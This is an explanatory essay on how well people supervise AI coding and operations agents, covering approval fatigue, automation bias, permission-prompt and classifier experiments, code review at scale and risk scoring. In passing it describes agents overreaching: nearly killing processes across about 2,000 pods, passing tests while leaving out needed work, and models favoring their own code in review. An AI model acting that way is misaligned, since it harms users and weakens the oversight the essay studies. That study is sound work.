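Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids the problem of self-reporting by analyzing usage records from Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

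Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that people follow the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

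According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. They may still be reviewing carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% if that share of commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because users often reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Still, people can judge a plan, whereas a single command may give them little information.

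*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

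### Why attention fails

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial plants. Designers automated the work they considered people unreliable at and left operators to watch the machines, but even a motivated person struggles to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they no longer practice, although they are supposed to take over when the automation fails. An engineer who has stopped investigating ordinary incidents may likewise struggle to judge an agent's diagnosis of an unusual one.

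Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for contrary evidence. It makes a wrong suggestion worse than no suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this on decisions about tutoring. Expertise helped somewhat, but when participants saw only a wrong answer from the AI, tutors still made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for laypeople. Participants who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

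In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers before giving their own. This made them much more accurate on questions the model had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the ones it got wrong. People who received help with parts of a question, without seeing the model's answer, didn't show the same imbalance.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers looked for problems planted in code. Some started from a review written by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mainly at the lines it pointed to, but did not find a greater number of severe problems than developers working alone. The group was small and the model is old, but a better model may not change where people look. If its comments are usually right, reviewers have even less reason to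 look elsewhere.

Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't reliably help the reviewer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers if they have to work on the task before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five other experiments in which people checked more when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. For the rollback request, this would mean showing the engineer the memory graphs, with release times marked, before the agent's conclusion.

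### Experiments with dangerous requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which couldn't actually run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

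Auto mode, which uses an automatic classifier to block risky actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with customers to protect. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so the 89% could partly reflect a classifier that blocks too much.

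Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers' judgment would have helped very little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Better approval prompts can improve these odds. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. The prompts differed in how much information they showed.

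| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

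A separate recorder produced the log without relying on the agent's account of its actions. Much of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, while the benefit of organizing those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last two rows differed by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval around that difference ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration.

Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than an engineer would normally see, and people probably pay less attention when danger is rare. At 33 seconds each, a hundred approvals a day would also take an engineer 55 minutes.

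There is much less evidence on how well people check an agent's diagnosis of a live fault. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) comes close. It studied eight on-call engineers who worked with an agent for eight weeks and made every decision themselves. But to measure how often engineers catch wrong diagnoses, experimenters would need to plant more of them than one team handles.

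### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers of finished code face the same pressure. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

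Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of the increase is due to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

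Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, so the shares understate the change. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more work in total but still fell behind. They still paid attention to AI-written code after the mandate, when pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author.

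The merge rate stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality here because the checks before merging had changed. The revert rate is more informative because reverts happen after release, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were careful.

A team reverts a change only after noticing a problem, and it may write a new fix instead. If an agent makes a search service cheaper to run by moving work to the database, nothing fails and nobody reverts the change. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. Even at a constant 1% revert rate, reverts grow from one to about three when pull requests grow from 100 to 310. At this company, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, less than pull requests did. The flat rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would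 also fit a company where the code had improved while review had become worse.

Agent-written code in public repositories also often lacks a recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Maintainers can inspect code without leaving a comment, so the share that no human inspected may be lower than 84%.

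*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI projects on GitHub, people formally reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so the lack of review seems to be concentrated among some contributors. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

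### What a doubled workload does to review

The same reviewers can let through more harmful changes without becoming less conscientious. In a hypothetical team, reviewers receive 100 changes a week, five of them harmful. They spend 20 minutes on each change, a little over 33 hours in total, and catch 80% of the harmful ones. The number of changes then doubles while the reviewers' total hours stay the same.

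| Week | Changes | Harmful | Minutes per reviewed change | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| After it, reviewing everything | 200 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After it, reviewing only the riskiest fifth | 200 | 10 | 50 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

In the second row, the catch rate falls to 60% because reviewers are rushed. Output has doubled, but the number of harmful changes that pass has quadrupled. In the third row, a program selects the 40 riskiest changes, which include eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers catch 80% of those eight and never see the other two.

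Sorting changes by risk helps the team catch only 0.4 more harmful changes a week than rushing through everything, and even that gain depends on how accurate the sorting is. If the riskiest fifth contained only six of the ten harmful changes, reviewers would catch 4.8, fewer than by rushing. At these catch rates, that fifth has to contain at least 7.5 of the ten for sorting to break even.

Reviewers would do better to spend 20 minutes on each of the 40 risky changes and 7.5 minutes on each of the rest. If the shorter reviews caught one of the two harmful changes among the rest, 2.6 would pass instead of 3.6. Automatic tests or a canary release that caught one of the two would have the same effect. Sorting therefore helps only if it is accurate and some other check covers the changes that reviewers skip.

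### Can software find the risky changes?

Meta's program for this kind of sorting is called Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's term for a code change). Meta trained a language model on past changes and the incidents they caused. The model reads a new change's code, description and test plan, and estimates the probability that the change will cause a serious incident.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports how well models ranked past changes by their risk of causing severe incidents. The 10% of changes that a simple statistical model rated riskiest included 27.9% of those that had caused severe incidents, and the riskiest half included 84.6%. Language models raised these shares to as much as about 42% and 89%.

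The paper gives no figure for the riskiest fifth of changes, but its other results imply a range. If each additional slice of less risky changes contains fewer incidents than the slice before, the riskiest fifth would contain between about 54% and 75% of incidents. The invented team needed 75% to break even. Meta's incidents may be harder to predict than the team's, and newer models may do better, but the 80% assumed in the invented example looks optimistic.

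Meta also uses the score to relax code freezes during sensitive periods. During a major event in 2024, it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. Meta (2025) reports "minimal production impact" but doesn't say how many incidents that means. Amazon's Prime Video faces a similar problem during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score designed for Prime Video, which is set to flag too much rather than too little. This makes it less likely to miss a risky change but leaves reviewers less time for each flagged change.

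Teams can also sort actions by what they do instead of predicting whether they are faulty. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes ranking actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Under this scheme, software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the minor ones and sends the rest to a person. This suits operations well because a team can usually tell in advance how widely an action will be felt, even if it can't tell whether the action is correct. Restarting one of 1,000 search machines affects few customers, while changing a shared database affects all of them.

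The team has to label which actions are reversible, since an agent that misunderstands a deletion may also mislabel it as reversible. Prompts could also show these labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends telling users whether they can recover from an action. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose work was limited, visible or reversible.

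*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention.

### Other ways to strengthen review

Adding a second reviewer has the best experimental support. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a trial at Meta that randomly assigned about half of more than 15,000 changes, all from the riskiest 5%, to a stricter process. Software added a recommended reviewer, and engineers who tried to go ahead without resolving the warning had to give a reason. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% in relative terms (for example, from 30% to about 33%). Engineers abandoned 13% more changes, and the time from submission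 to release rose by only 0.45%.

Because assignment was random, the process probably caused these differences. But the outcome was the risk score, not the number of incidents, and code authors could avoid the warning by reworking their changes until the score fell. Reviewers' active time rose by only about 1%. The experiment shows that people responded to the warning, and makes it plausible that fewer harmful changes got through.

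Two reviewers who each catch 60% of harmful changes would together catch 84% if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes are usually related, because both may read the same misleading description or assume that the other has checked the details. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that language models reviewing code may favor work that resembles their own, so a second copy of the model that wrote a change is a poor substitute for an independent check.

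Tests can provide that independence if the agent can't edit them or fit its code to them. They're also the obvious check for changes that no person reads. But the performance experiments showed that a program can pass hidden tests and still leave out work that users need. A reviewer who knows what the tests cover can concentrate on the rest.

Small changes are easier to understand, and to reverse if they go wrong. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had larger changes to read as well as more of them. But splitting a change can hide its purpose. Four small pull requests may each look harmless but together expose customer data, much as the harmless-looking `report.csv` did, so someone still has to review the plan as a whole.

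Naming an owner makes one person responsible for understanding a change and dealing with its consequences. Meta does this by returning an agent's fix to the developer who wrote the original code. This works less well if the owner has 40 other changes waiting, because they have less time to read each one.

Teams can test whether any of this works by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment. A team might insert 50 harmful but disabled changes over several months and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 74%. That estimate is imprecise but more informative than a count of approvals. Reviewers would also see harmful changes more often, which may help them stay alert. The team has to block the planted changes from release even if every reviewer approves them, and too many would take time away from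 real changes.

### Waiting for approval during an outage

A team usually has time to review an ordinary pull request carefully, but may not have it during an outage. If the on-call engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and read the evidence, the wait for her approval is more than twice as long as the downtime a 99.99% availability objective allows in a month.

An unattended agent can also widen an outage. Suppose two regions each run at 60% of capacity and one starts to fail. If the agent moves all traffic to the healthy region, demand there rises to 120% of capacity and customers in both regions lose service.

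A simple calculation shows where the two concerns lead to different answers. Waiting for approval shortens outages on average only if

p · c · H > D

where p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, c is the chance that the approver catches a harmful action, H is the extra downtime it would cause and D is the delay. Suppose one action in ten is harmful, the approver catches 80% of those, and a harmful action adds an hour. Approval then saves 0.1 · 0.8 · 60 = 4.8 minutes on average and costs ten. If a harmful action would instead destroy data that takes 24 hours to restore, approval saves about 115 minutes. Even an approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would save almost 20. The calculation treats all downtime alike and ignores data that nobody can restore, which makes the case for approval stronger still.

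People who worry mainly about delay and those who worry mainly about unattended action would therefore agree on many cases. They would probably pre-approve the following.

| Action | If delay is the main worry | If unattended action is the main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry or open a pull request | Pre-approve | Pre-approve |
| Restart one copy of a service that stores no data | Pre-approve | Pre-approve, with a limit per hour |
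| Roll back the latest release when stored data hasn't changed | Pre-approve | Pre-approve only where the team has practiced it |
| Move traffic to another region | Pre-approve if measurements show enough spare capacity | Ask |
| Change a setting that many services share | Ask | Ask |
| Delete data, widen permissions or turn off backups | Never without approval | Never without approval |

Writing such a list saves time only if people commit to it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting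 something.

The group with rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so most decisions came back to them later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through, roughly 20 percentage points more than in the group asked to approve each action. Humans had approved most of the unwanted actions that ran. Engineers might write better rules for systems they know, but the result is a reason to avoid lists that use "ask" for almost everything.

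Automatic approval can handle some routine decisions. Anthropic says auto mode stopped an internal agent that was about to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and delete running training jobs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice fits the calculation above if such requests are rare enough for the reviewer to read each one.

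### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of harmful actions that reviewers must catch.

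An infrastructure agent would count as high-risk mainly if it served as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, water supply or critical digital infrastructure. An agent that tunes an online shop's search service would normally not count. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
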